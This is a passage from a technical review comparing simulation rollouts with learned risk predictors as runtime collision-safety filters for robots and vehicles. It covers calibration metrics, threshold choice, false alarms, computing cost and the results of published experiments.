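Here n_b is the number of decisions in group b, f_b is its collision frequency and p̄_b is its average prediction. In the example, the ECE is only 0.0036, because the worst group contains 1 per cent of the decisions. *Beyond the Cube* compares predictions and frequencies on logarithmic scales instead, so a fourfold underestimate counts the same at 0.1 per cent as at 10 per cent. It also reports the share of actual collisions for which a method had predicted a risk of exactly zero.

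The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-c_i)^2$$

Like the cross-entropy (log loss) used in training, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the predictions equal the true probabilities. But when collisions are rare, a low score is little evidence that a predictor is useful. If every decision in a group receives the group's average prediction, the predictor in the table scores 0.0047. A constant forecast of 0.49 per cent scores 0.0049, even though it cannot distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

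Researchers therefore also report the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the predictor's Brier score to the constant forecast's. A skill score of 0 means no improvement over the constant forecast, and 1 means perfect prediction. Here it is about 0.03. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found the same pattern in forecasts of whether computer programs would run correctly, where recalibration substantially reduced the Brier score but the skill score stayed minimal.

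Log loss exposes confident mistakes better than the Brier score does. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) points out that the Brier penalty for one prediction cannot exceed 1, while log loss has no upper limit. If a collision occurs, predicting a risk of 0.01 per cent rather than 1 per cent barely changes the Brier penalty but doubles the log loss, from 4.6 to 9.2.

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* uses the Brier score and log loss to test a planner that estimates risk from random samples. In simulation, the researchers deliberately made the planner overconfident about its own position and the pedestrians' movements. In the most crowded scene, it predicted an average risk of 0.09 per cent, but the robot was in collision in 4.82 per cent of time steps. The planner's Brier score was 0.047, almost the same as the 0.046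 for a constant forecast of 4.82 per cent, but its log loss was 1.04, compared with about 0.19 for the constant forecast.

Part of that gap may come from mismatched definitions. According to the published formulas, the planner counts a collision if a pedestrian's centre is inside a square 0.8 metres wide around the robot. The test counts any distance below 0.8 metres between the centres, which covers about three times the area. This mismatch cannot explain a fiftyfold difference, but it could explain the smaller gap between a predicted risk of 1.59 per cent and an observed frequency of 4.06 per cent. That gap occurred under the settings meant to make the pedestrian forecasts too cautious and the robot's position estimate overconfident.

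### Repeating the test for rare and dangerous situations

Grouping by predicted risk can also hide errors. Suppose the predictor outputs 0.04 for every pedestrian near the robot, but the true risk is 0.02 for adults and 0.10 for children. If a quarter of the pedestrians are children, the average true risk is also 0.04, so the reliability diagram shows no error. The engineer has to repeat the comparison separately for children, blind corners, wet floors and other situations where errors would be dangerous.

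Errors are especially likely in rare situations. Wang, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles from Spatio-Temporal Probabilistic Occupancy Heatmaps*, explain that ordinary driving dominates the data of networks that predict traffic and that the usual training objectives favour frequent behaviour, so sudden braking and aggressive lane changes are underrepresented. A random test set also contains few such cases, so engineers need to create them deliberately. If a test includes only 30 decisions involving children, all 30 could be collision-free even with a true risk of almost 10 per cent per decision.

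Mao and colleagues measured how unfamiliar images affect a predictor's errors. Some of their predictors first forecast what the camera will see, then use a second network to judge whether the forecast image is safe. For the racing car, this second network classified 0.4 per cent of unsafe images as safe under normal conditions, but 53 per cent in a set of strongly distorted forecasts. For a small physical car, the error rate rose from 2.7 to 18 per cent.

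Adapting the network during operation reduced these errors. For each image, the method creates several altered versions, for example with a different rotation or contrast, and adjusts the network to give a consistent and confident answer across them, without new labels. The error rate on distorted images fell to 7 per cent for the racing car and 9 per cent for the physical car, but only from 21.5 to 16.7 per cent for the pole. Adaptation does not replace testing, because a network can be consistent and confident about a wrong answer.

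### Correcting the probabilities after training

If the test reveals a steady bias, the engineer can recalibrate the predictor by fitting a function that converts its outputs into better probabilities. This requires separate data with known outcomes. Temperature scaling divides the number f that the network produces before the final conversion by a constant T:

$$p_{\text{new}}=\sigma(f/T)$$

Temperature scaling cannot repair the example table because it either raises all risks below one half or lowers them all. The table requires lowering 0.4 per cent and raising 4 per cent. Platt scaling can do both because it adjusts two numbers, a and b, in σ(af + b). Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, so it could replace the three predictions with 0.2, 1 and 22 per cent. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) warns that this flexibility also makes it more likely to fit chance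 patterns in the data.

After that correction, a threshold of 0.05 would stop the dangerous actions. Lowering the original threshold from 0.05 to 0.03 would have stopped the same actions, because recalibration of this kind doesn't reverse the order of any two predictions. Recalibration makes the threshold correspond to the actual probability of a collision, but it cannot distinguish a child from an adult if the network gives both the same output.

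Mao and colleagues tested eight network designs at three horizons for each system, choosing among several recalibration methods. For the simulated racing car, the expected calibration error (ECE) after recalibration was below 0.05 in every case. With one simple design, it fell from 0.072 to 0.008 at the shortest horizon. On the physical car, recalibration reduced the same design's ECE from 0.280 to 0.075 at the longest horizon, but errors of up to 0.24 remained for other designs. Some of the initial error probably came from oversampling to equalize the numbers of safe and unsafe training examples.

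A predictor can also rank actions well but give misleading probabilities. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, trained a collision predictor for a simulated robot arm with and without a calibration term in the loss. The probability that it scored a random collision above a random safe case was 0.88 with the term and 0.87 without it, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.04 with the term and 0.14 without it. In a separate check on 1,000 cases, temperature scaling reduced one trained network's ECE only from 0.072 to 0.052.

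Overstating the uncertainty is not a reliable alternative. In the crowded scene of *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, overstating only the uncertainty about the pedestrians gave a success rate of 95 per cent. When the researchers also overstated the uncertainty about the robot's position, the success rate fell to 67 per cent and the predicted risk halved. They attribute this to probability dilution: the planner spread the possible positions over such a large area that the predicted risk at any one place was small.

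### Missed collisions and false alarms

A missed collision is a dangerous action that the filter allows, and a false alarm is a safe action that it replaces. The detection rate is the share of dangerous actions that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe actions that raise one.

When danger is rare, a small false-alarm rate still produces many false alarms. Suppose 1 decision in 1,000 is dangerous, and the predictor flags 95 per cent of dangerous decisions and 5 per cent of safe ones. In 1,000 decisions, it raises an average of 0.95 real alarms and 999 × 0.05 = 49.95 false ones. That makes about 51 alarms, of which about 2 per cent are real. The delivery robot makes 1,000 decisions in 100 seconds, so its filter would intervene about once every 2 seconds. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.1 per cent.

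Raising the detection rate usually increases the share of alarms that are false. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* set a learned filter to miss about 2 per cent of hazards, and one version then refused 19 per cent of safe actions. If 1 decision in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 0.5 per cent of that version's alarms would be real.

Steinecker and colleagues report how many of 50 collisions CollisionPro detected at different thresholds. The table gives some of their results for the 2-second risk, with warning time measured back from the collision.

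| Warning time | Threshold 0.0125 | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.4 s | 100% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.4–0.8 s | 100% | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.8–1.2 s | 98% | 88% | 86% | 72% |
| 1.2–1.6 s | 96% | 64% | 60% | 50% |
| 1.6–2.0 s | 88% | 66% | 50% | 38% |

For collisions 1.6 to 2.0 seconds ahead, the detection rate falls from 88 per cent at a threshold of 0.0125 to 38 per cent at 0.2. With 50 collisions, the 95 per cent ranges are about 76 to 94 per cent and 26 to 52 per cent, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise from 64 to 66 per cent at a threshold of 0.05 is a difference of one collision.

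Steinecker and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. They argue that false alarms do not exist in a probabilistic framework, since a prediction above zero is not wrong just because no collision follows. This is true of a single prediction. If the risk is 10 per cent, nine out of ten such situations should end without a collision.

But the same reasoning applies to detections. A collision after a prediction of 1 per cent does not prove that prediction wrong either, yet they report detection rates. Operators also need a false-alarm rate to know how often the filter would stop actions that would have ended safely. Even with a perfect predictor, a filter with a threshold of 0.0125 would stop many such actions. Without the false-alarm rate, the 88 per cent is hard to interpret, since a network that always output 0.02 would detect every collision at that threshold.

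They recommend judging the network by its average errors instead. Its average signed error settled near zero, but the predictor in the calibration table also has an average signed error near zero, and it underestimates the collision risk in its most dangerous group more than fivefold. A reliability diagram would have avoided their objection and tested the probabilities directly.

### From costs to a threshold

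In principle, the threshold follows from the costs of the two mistakes. Let C_o be the cost of an override, such as the delay it causes, and C_c the cost of a collision. An override is worthwhile if the collision cost it saves on average is greater than its own cost:

$$\left[R_N(s,a)-R_N(s,a_B)\right]C_c>C_o$$

Here a is the proposed action and a_B is the backup policy's action. If the backup action removes practically all the risk, this becomes

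$$R_N(s,a)>\frac{C_o}{C_c}$$

so the threshold is the ratio of the costs. The corridor threshold of 0.05 implies that a collision is only 20 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. If a stop costs 10 cents and a collision costs 1,000 dollars, the threshold should be 0.0001. The engineer would need about 30,000 collision-free test decisions just to support a bound at that level.

The formula also treats each decision separately. Suppose stopping now leaves a risk of 0.03, and every step of waiting adds 0.01. If a collision is 20 times as bad as a stop, waiting one step is only a fifth as bad as stopping, so the filter waits. It makes the same comparison at the next step and waits again. After five steps, the added risk is as bad as a stop, although no single comparison favoured stopping.

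It is therefore better to choose the threshold by running the complete system, which is called a closed-loop test. The engineer runs the task policy with the filter at perhaps ten thresholds, long enough at each to record a useful number of collisions. Plotting the override rate against the average time to collision, as Kiemel and colleagues do, shows how much each additional override improves safety. If collisions occur independently, the estimate of the average time has a standard error of about 32 per cent after ten collisions and 10 per cent after 100.

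The curve also makes comparisons between predictors fairer. Suppose the agent collides every two hours when predictor A replaces 3 per cent of its actions, and every five hours when predictor B replaces 8 per cent. Neither predictor is clearly better. But if lowering A's threshold extends the time between collisions to five hours while replacing 6 per cent of actions, A is better at that level of safety. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) found that three rules for detecting danger differed markedly at small fixed safety margins, but performed similarly when the researchers tested each over its own range of margins.

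Many papers report results at only one threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, Yan and colleagues' system corrected 12.7 per cent of their drone's actions on average, and between 6.1 and 23.9 per cent depending on the route. Their results don't show whether a lower threshold would have prevented the three failed flights or how many more corrections it would have required.

An evaluation should report task success alongside the curve, because a robot can maintain a long time to collision by staying parked. In a simulation by Zhong and colleagues, a robot that chose randomly among the actions its safety check allowed had a collision rate of 7 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a robot that used learned predictions without the check. But the random robot completed only 31 per cent of its tasks and got stuck in 22 per cent of runs.

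### Alarms that come too late

A detection helps only if the backup policy still has time to act. The vehicle in the earlier wall example drives at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 2 seconds to stop. If the alarm comes 0.4 seconds before impact, braking reduces its speed by at most 2 m/s. CollisionPro's detection rate of at least 98 per cent in the last 0.4 seconds is therefore almost useless for this vehicle, and the detection rates for 1.6 to 2.0 seconds before impact matter most.

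Even an early detection does not prove that the car could have avoided the crash. The car in the CollisionPro simulations already braked whenever a simple forecast predicted a collision within 1.5 seconds, so the 50 test cases are crashes that this rule failed to prevent. To check whether an alarm came early enough, an engineer can restart the simulation from the first alarm and let the backup policy take over. If the car still crashes, the alarm was too late, and the engineer should count the collision as missed.

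The remedy for a late reaction depends on its cause. The drone of Yan and colleagues reacted late mainly because its predictions were inaccurate, so more training near obstacles might help. In one of the CollisionPro examples, however, the evidence of danger became visible only about a second before impact. Lowering the risk threshold cannot reveal a pedestrian hidden behind a van, so the car would have to drive more slowly where its view is blocked.

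Trying to reduce false alarms can also delay intervention. If the filter waits for three alarms in a row, it intervenes at least 0.2 seconds later, and the vehicle travels another 2 metres. Slow cameras and computers add to the delay. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, therefore requires evidence of both timing and calibration for a learned check that authorises actions.

### When the filter stops the agent for good

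A filter can also keep an agent from ever finishing its task. Suppose the predictor overestimates the risk near a doorway. The robot approaches, the filter stops it, and the task policy proposes driving forward again. Since the robot and its surroundings haven't changed, the predictor outputs the same estimate, and the filter stops the robot again. If the task policy always proposes the same action in the same state, this can continue indefinitely.

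Corrections can create a loop even if the robot keeps moving. Yan and colleagues first adjusted the drone's commands in whatever direction reduced the predicted risk fastest. The adjustments sometimes alternated between left and right, so the drone swung from side to side. They therefore switched to the small, fixed corrections described earlier.

The backup policy's action after an alarm strongly affects both safety and task success. In the battery-recycling tests, retreating from the hazard preserved substantially more task success than holding still when both used the same rule and margin for detecting danger. Making the smallest possible correction left considerably more danger, because the robot could remain close to the hazard, and did not measurably improve task success. Zhong and colleagues use a sequence of responses: stop, reverse to the last position from which an allowed action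 existed, search for new actions, and ask a human operator for help. They recommend reporting how often the robot reaches each stage.

Using two thresholds reduces rapid switching. For example, the filter could take control when the predicted risk rises above 0.05 and return it only when the risk falls below 0.03. But if the predictor's output never falls below 0.03 near the doorway, the robot would stay there permanently, so the filter also needs a time limit or a route away from the doorway. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* observes that most filters use an all-or-nothing rule, and that researchers have paid relatively little attention to how a filter should intervene.

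A task policy can learn to avoid unnecessary overrides if it trains with the filter in place. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the agent learns to do this by experiencing the consequences of each intervention during training. An agent trained this way has to keep using the same filter afterwards, and it may also learn to exploit the predictor's errors.

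## Experiments that compare the two directly

To compare rollouts with a risk predictor fairly, an engineer would test both with the same task policy, backup policy and starting states, tune both methods to the same override rate, and count the computing time. No published experiment seems to meet all these conditions, but a few come close enough to show where each method has an advantage.

### Predictable and unpredictable obstacles

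Kiemel and colleagues had a simulated robot arm take random actions and checked each one with a single rollout. They started every run in a state from which the backup policy could avoid a collision for 3 seconds, so an unsafe start could not explain the failures. They also ran deterministic versions of the ball and human scenes, in which the simulator had the path of the next ball or hand movement in advance. The table shows the average time to a collision, in seconds, for different horizons. The last column is for a backup policy that only brakes.

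| Scene | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | Braking only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space (deterministic) | 6.8 | 170 | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 13.9 |
| Ball, random | 10.4 | 64 | 160 | 116 | 21.3 |
| Ball, made deterministic | 10.9 | 69 | 165 | 182 | – |
| Human, random | 11.1 | 63 | 72 | 65 | 31.9 |
| Human, made deterministic | 11.3 | 701 | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | – |

Randomness hurt performance most in the human scene. With a 20-step horizon, knowing the hand's target raised the average time to a collision from 72 seconds to more than 2,000, a factor of at least 28. Even with a half-second horizon, it raised the average elevenfold.

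In the ball scene, randomness made almost no difference at 20 steps. At 30 steps, the average time fell from 160 to 116 seconds in the random version but rose from 165 to 182 in the deterministic one. Only the next throw is random, and the longer horizon brings more of these unknown throws into the rollout. Kiemel and colleagues explain that a single simulation of a random environment becomes less informative the further ahead it runs. They give no error bars, however, and it would take roughly 80 collisions at each horizon to rule out chance as the reason for the drop in the random version.

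Surprisingly, the arm lasted longer in the ball scene with filtered random actions than with the backup policy in control throughout, where it averaged 85 seconds. The starting conditions differed slightly, but the filter also has more chances to avoid a collision. If the backup policy is heading for one, the filter checks each new random action and takes it if the rollout contains no collision.

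Kiemel and colleagues always ran only one simulation per decision. In the human scene, that simulation draws a single target for the hand, usually the wrong one. The 72 seconds therefore show how poorly a single rollout handles randomness, but not how a filter would perform if it simulated 100 possible targets and counted the collisions.

### Risk networks on the same arm

When Kiemel and colleagues tested random actions, the network that received a forecast of the next state performed best in all three scenes. They then trained task policies to move the arm to one random target after another. In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for the network that takes the current state and the action, and the second is for the network that takes the forecast next state. For each row, they chose a risk threshold that gave the stated override rate before training.

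| Scene | Override rate before training | Seconds to a collision | Targets per second | Override rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 14.0% | 423 / 887 | 1.01 / 0.94 | 9.1% / 8.8% |
| Space | 16.5% | 428 / 1,647 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 10.0% / 8.8% |
| Ball | 15.0% | 69 / 69 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 18.2% / 17.7% |
| Ball | 30.0% | 89 / 83 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 29.4% / 31.1% |
| Human | 6.5% | 96 / 114 | 0.79 / 0.70 | 10.0% / 12.7% |
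| Human | 7.5% | 191 / 139 | 0.49 / 0.63 | 16.3% / 16.8% |

The forecast clearly helped in the space scene, where the obstacles' next positions are certain. In the other two scenes, the networks performed similarly. A stricter threshold usually lengthened the time to a collision but slowed the arm down. In the human scene, the override rate rose during training, and in the last row it more than doubled. Training with a filter therefore does not necessarily teach a task policy to avoid overrides.

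These results are not directly comparable with the simulation results because the task policies differ. In the space scene, simulation achieved more than 2,000 seconds with random actions, while the networks achieved between 423 and 1,647 seconds with trained policies. A trained policy moves towards its targets, so it may enter dangerous areas more or less often than a random one.

This effect can be large. In the basketball task, where the arm drops balls into moving hoops, the trained arm went more than 20,000 seconds between collisions with the state-and-action network in the human scene, compared with 96 to 191 seconds in the reaching task. The paper does not report override rates for basketball, so a stricter threshold may account for part of the difference.

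The closest comparison to the random-action simulations comes from a simplified space scene with no table, no self-collisions and spheres for obstacles. There, an untrained task policy, whose actions are close to random, lasted 855 seconds with the state-and-action network at an override rate of 7.1 per cent. With simulation, random actions lasted more than 2,000 seconds in the full scene at an override rate of 7.5 per cent. This fits Kiemel and colleagues' conclusion that simulation gives the best results in deterministic environments, although the spheres may have left the arm less room to move.

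The simplified scene also included an older filter, which solves an optimisation problem to find the nearest safe command. It replaced or changed 12.3 per cent of the untrained policy's actions and lasted only 36 seconds.

### The same backup policy with two checks

Oh and colleagues kept the backup policy almost the same and changed the check. They used a simulated two-wheeled car in two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test environments. In the first, the car drives past four pillars to a goal, all inside a square wall. In the second, it earns rewards for driving fast around a circle inside a wall.

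Training the backup policy took 2 million simulation steps and also produced a safety value function. One filter used this function to judge whether the car was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the backup policy for up to 100 steps, and accepted the action if the car slowed almost to a stop without a collision. A stationary car stays safe because the walls and pillars do not move.

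They then trained a task policy with each filter five times, using different random seeds. The rollout filter had no violations in either task. The value filter had some, which Oh and colleagues attribute to errors in the neural network. They plot the running total but don't give the number in the text. The total was lower than for either of two learning methods that used no filter.

The five runs total 500,000 steps in the goal task and 750,000 in the circle task. With zero violations, and assuming violations occur independently, the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is about 6 per million steps in the goal task and 4 per million in the circle task. At ten decisions a second, a million steps would be about 28 hours of driving.

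The safer filter did not make the task policy worse. In the goal task, the two filters led to nearly identical rewards. In the circle task, the policy learned faster and reached a higher reward with the rollout filter. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter removed unproductive attempts to drive into the wall, so the car spent more of its training on useful driving.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The paper describes the value filter as checking whether the current state is safe. If the filter did not also use the proposed action, some violations may have happened because it intervened too late, the problem Kiemel and colleagues found with networks given only the current state. The rollout filter also had a separate stop command for the end of the manoeuvre. The researchers tried several thresholds for the value filter and kept the one with the highest reward and fewest violations,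 so the results do not show how much safer a stricter threshold would have been. They also report no override rates or computing times.

The appendix doesn't specify which simulator ran the rollouts. It was probably a copy of the environment, because the paper calls the rollout filter provably valid for these tasks, and that requires a simulator that matches the environment exactly. If so, the rollout filter had no model error, and its zero violations are what the proof predicts. The value filter's violations show how much accuracy the network lost even with training data from the right environment.

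An earlier method from some of the same researchers, *ISAACS* (2022), produced similar results. It trains a backup policy against a second network that learns to cause failures through disturbances. At runtime, the robust version of its filter allows an action only if the rollout that follows it is certified safe for a range of disturbances. The *ISAACS* poster reports no violations with this filter. Simpler filters, based on a single simulated contest or on the learned value function, failed in rare cases. This suggests that the safety of a rollout-based filter also depends on which disturbances the rollout covers.

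### What happens when the surroundings change

In the experiments described so far, the predictor worked in surroundings like those it was trained in. In *Sim2CBF*, Knoedler, Liu and colleagues (2026) also changed the surroundings after training. Their simulated car had to pass obstacles using camera images, and both types of filter relied on a world model trained on such images.

For each of several candidate commands, the rollout filter simulated 50 possible futures and took the smallest safety margin among them. It then interpolated the margins of commands in between. As the margin shrank, it shifted the final command towards the backup policy's command. The learned filter used a neural network to score the safety of each sampled command directly. Knoedler and colleagues also tested a rollout filter with this simpler sampling rule, and this version is a closer match for the learned filter.

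The table shows the percentage of 100 runs in which the car passed the obstacles safely. The third column gives the average change to the task policy's commands in the first test.

| Filter | Two obstacles | Average change | One obstacle, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 0 | – |
| Rollouts, full method | 95% | 0.67 | 94% |
| Rollouts, sampled commands | 82% | 0.49 | 94% |
| Learned network, sampled commands | 100% | 0.17 | 11% |

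In the first test, the learned filter was at least as safe as the full rollout method and changed the commands much less. The difference between 100 and 95 per cent could be due to chance, but the difference between 100 and 82 per cent, with the same sampling rule, is too large to be due to chance.

The learned filter also had a better backup policy. The filter was trained on a policy that already tended to choose safe actions, while the rollout filter used a simple policy that chose the action with the largest margin one step ahead. Knoedler and colleagues think this is why the rollout filter intervened earlier and more strongly. They also suggest that the learned filter benefited from random samples of the world model during training, while the rollout filter used only 50 samples for each estimate. The test therefore doesn't show that a learned network is more accurate than rollouts with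 the same backup policy.

For the second test, Knoedler and colleagues replaced the two obstacles with one in the middle. They retrained the world model and the function that calculates the safety margin, but left the learned filter unchanged. The filter's success rate fell to 11 per cent, while the full rollout method was almost unaffected.

The new obstacle may not be the only reason for this collapse. The learned filter's input is the world model's internal description of the scene, a list of numbers whose meaning can change when the world model is retrained, so the old filter may have given wrong outputs even for familiar scenes. A network that takes measured positions as input, such as the one in the delivery robot, might perform better with a new obstacle. Retraining the filter would probably have restored much of its performance, but Knoedler and colleagues did not test this.

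The rollout filter also needed retraining because its world model was a neural network. A filter with a conventional physics simulator would have needed only the new obstacle's position and shape.

### Telling two actions apart

A predictor can detect a dangerous situation without identifying which action would make it safer. Suppose the delivery robot's network has learned to associate a nearby pedestrian with danger. It will warn of danger at the right time, but if it gives steering left and steering right the same score, it can't help the robot choose between them.

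Bolla (2026) measured this difference for simulated robot arms in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*. The arms' task policies turn camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of movements. Because these policies are partly random, a filter can sample several sequences and choose the safest. Violations included pushing the wrong object by more than 5 millimetres, using too much force, tilting a carried object and the arm hitting itself.

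Bolla's filter copies the exact simulator state and simulates the first sequence for half a second. If it finds a violation, it simulates 15 alternatives and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all of them are unsafe, it also tries two short lifting movements. On one set of tasks, the share of runs without a violation rose from 70.5 to 94 per cent, while task success fell from 88 to 83 per cent.

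Bolla trained six networks to predict violations from simulator records of 46,202 decisions. Five received the proposed movements, and one received only the current state. When an unsafe case and a safe case came from anywhere in the test data, the best network scored the unsafe one higher 86 per cent of the time. The network that received only the current state did just as well. When both cases came from the same state, the five networks that received the movements ranked them correctly only 55 to 56 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

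In the tests in the previous section, a predictor could have a high detection rate across the whole test set simply by recognising dangerous states. To find out whether it can also predict how the risk depends on the action, an engineer has to restart the simulator from the same state with different actions and compare the predicted risks with the outcomes.

All of Bolla's training data came from one task policy, and only 1,641 of the decisions included both safe and unsafe options, so the result does not show that networks in general cannot do this. More decisions with both kinds of option might help, although giving the existing ones more weight did not. The best network chose a safe sequence 56 per cent of the time when the first one was unsafe, compared with 39 per cent for a random choice.

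A filter also may not need to rank many proposals. In further tests, Bolla's simulator tested only the two lifting movements whenever the first sequence was unsafe. The share of safe runs was within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's on one set of tasks and within 3.5 points on the other. Most of the benefit came from accurately comparing the proposed action with a simple backup.

The simulator's advantage depended on an accurate starting state. When Bolla added random errors with a median of 3.2 millimetres to the objects' positions, the filter lost 70 per cent of its safety gain on one set of tasks and 34 per cent on the other. Part of the loss occurred because the simulator wrongly treated some objects as already displaced by more than 5 millimetres, so it could not detect a new violation.

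A vision system with a median error of 0.56 millimetres for objects the robot should leave alone gave worse results than random errors of about that size. One in ten of its errors for these objects exceeded 3.4 millimetres, and its errors for the objects the robot was handling were larger. A delivery robot that keeps half a metre from pedestrians can tolerate much larger errors, but it has the same problem when its errors are about as large as its safety margin.

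### Computing time during operation

In Kiemel and colleagues' experiments, a 20-step simulation took 235 per cent of the available time in the space scene, 239 per cent in the random ball scene and 474 per cent in the random human scene. Decisions were due every tenth of a second, so the simulation took 0.24 to 0.47 seconds per decision. Even a 5-step simulation was too slow for real time on their desktop processor. With risk networks, the whole system used only about 9 to 19 per cent of the available time, which made it 22 to 27 times faster than with the 20-step simulation. The choice of network input made almost no difference to the computing time.

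At these speeds, simulating many futures one after another takes too long. One 20-step rollout in the space scene takes about 0.2 seconds, so 100 would take 20 seconds per decision. The filter in Bolla's experiments was also too slow. It took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds when the first sequence was safe and 5 to 8 seconds when it was not, while the robot acted for only 0.25 seconds between decisions.

Simulation on a graphics processor can be much faster. Knoedler and colleagues tested their rollout filter on a real robot arm. An operator steered the arm into a cereal box, and the filter kept the box from toppling. Each decision took 45 milliseconds on average and at most 66 milliseconds. By the formula in their paper, each decision required 500 rollouts of 100 steps, or 50,000 simulated steps, so each step took about 0.9 microseconds on average. At that rate, the delivery robot's 2,995 rollouts, which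 total 59,900 steps, would take 54 milliseconds, about half the time available. A corridor full of moving people may be slower to simulate than one arm and one box.

Slow estimates can cause collisions because the vehicle keeps moving while the filter calculates. Allen, Xiao and Rus (2023) tested this in *Learned Risk Metric Maps for Kinodynamic Systems* with a simulated car and a driver who ignored obstacles. Simulated time continued while each filter computed. They compared a risk network with two mathematical methods, but not with rollouts.

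The network took 2.4 milliseconds per decision, and the car collided in 30 per cent of runs. With a control barrier function, which took 53 milliseconds, the car collided in 35 per cent of runs, and without a filter it collided in 55 per cent. The network used only 12 distance measurements around the car, while the barrier function used the position of every obstacle. The third method, based on reachability analysis, took 344 milliseconds per decision, during which a car at 10 m/s would travel 3.4 metres. The car collided in 46 per cent of runs with this method, although it was tested with only one obstacle instead of five.

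Allen and colleagues credit the network's speed for much of its success, but the filters also used different evasive manoeuvres, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of delay. The network was also more likely than the barrier function to stop the car for the rest of the run. The car neither reached the goal nor hit an obstacle before time ran out in 25 per cent of the network's runs, compared with 19 per cent of the barrier function's.

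### When training pays for itself

A predictor saves computing time at every decision but costs time in advance. The number of decisions after which it has saved as much as it cost is

$$D=\frac{M\,t_r+T}{n\,t_r-t_q}$$

where M is the number of training rollouts, t_r is the time per rollout, and T is the time needed to train the network. At each decision, the filter would otherwise run n rollouts, and t_q is the time it takes to use the network instead. The formula applies only if the network is faster than the rollouts it replaces.

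At 0.2 seconds per rollout, as in the space scene, generating a million training rollouts takes about 56 hours on one processor. The million comes from the earlier delivery robot example. Training the network is assumed to take an hour, and using it takes 0.01 seconds.

| Rollouts replaced at each decision | Decisions to break even | Operating time at ten decisions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,070,000 | 30 hours |
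| 100 | 10,200 | 17 minutes |
| 2,995 | 340 | 34 seconds |

In a stochastic environment, the network replaces many rollouts, so it quickly saves as much computation as its training took. In a deterministic environment it replaces only one, so a single robot would have to operate for more than a day to save that much. A fleet of 100 robots sharing the network would do so in 18 minutes.

With a faster simulator that takes 0.9 microseconds per step, generating the million rollouts takes only 18 seconds, so the hour of training accounts for nearly all of the initial time. The faster simulator also shortens the 2,995 rollouts at each decision, so the network saves only about 44 milliseconds per decision and takes 2.3 hours of use to make up the initial time.

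The count starts again whenever the engineer has to retrain the network. If a warehouse changes its layout every day, one robot that needs a single rollout per decision will never use the same network for 30 hours. Simulation then uses less computing time overall, if it is fast enough to run on the robot. If it isn't, as with the processor that Kiemel and colleagues used, the break-even point is irrelevant and the engineer has to choose between a predictor and a faster computer.

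Both methods need a backup policy, so it does not affect the comparison. In the method of Oh and colleagues, training the backup policy also produces the value function. Their learned check therefore needs no separate training data and saves time from the first decision, but it also leads to the violations described above.

Simulation takes especially large amounts of computing time when an agent is still learning, because the agent may need to make millions of decisions before it is useful. Based on the computing times from the space scene, 10 million filtered decisions would take 27 days on one processor with simulation. They would take about one day with a risk network, plus about two and a half days to prepare the network.

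### Evidence from real machines

The experiments on real robots mostly show that a method can run outside simulation, without comparing it with the alternative. Kiemel and colleagues ran a policy trained with a risk network on a real arm in the space scene and assumed that the obstacles moved exactly as in training. Knoedler and colleagues describe two representative trials with the cereal box in detail but report no failure rate, and they did not test a learned filter on it. In simulation, 92 per cent of 50 trials of a related box task were safe.

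In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues describe the rollout procedure that Oh and colleagues later adopted. Their filter simulates a contest between the robot's backup policy and an opponent that tries to make it fail. They tested it on two kinds of four-legged robot, without further training on the real machines. They report that it kept the robots safe more effectively when people tugged at them or the ground differed from the simulation. This is stronger evidence than a demonstration in familiar conditions, because the simulator did not include everything the robots encountered.

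No published study appears to compare rollouts with risk predictors on a robot or vehicle in commercial service. Such a comparison would need records of the filter's estimates as well as the collisions, because a low number of collisions could be due to the filter, the task policy or quiet surroundings. An operator could let one method control the robot while the other runs in the background, and record each time they choose different actions. The operator would still have to simulate the outcome of the action the robot did not take.

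## Combining simulation and learned prediction

An engineer can use rollouts and a risk predictor together. The predictor can pick out the actions worth simulating, or a network can estimate the risk beyond the end of a short rollout. Learned forecasts can determine how people move in a simulation that uses physics for the robot, or a world model can replace the physics engine entirely. Each combination saves time or covers something the simulator cannot, but some error always remains.

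### Screening actions with a predictor

In screening, the filter first runs the risk predictor on every proposed action. If the predicted risk is clearly low, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it simulates the action and uses the result to decide whether to allow it.

In the space scene of Kiemel and colleagues, the risk network took 8.7 per cent of real time and the 20-step simulation took 235 per cent. They did not combine the two. If a filter ran the network on every decision and used its predictions to select one in ten for simulation, the average computing time would be 8.7 + 0.1 × 235, or about 32 per cent of real time. The average would stay below 100 per cent if the filter simulated less than about 39 per cent of its decisions.

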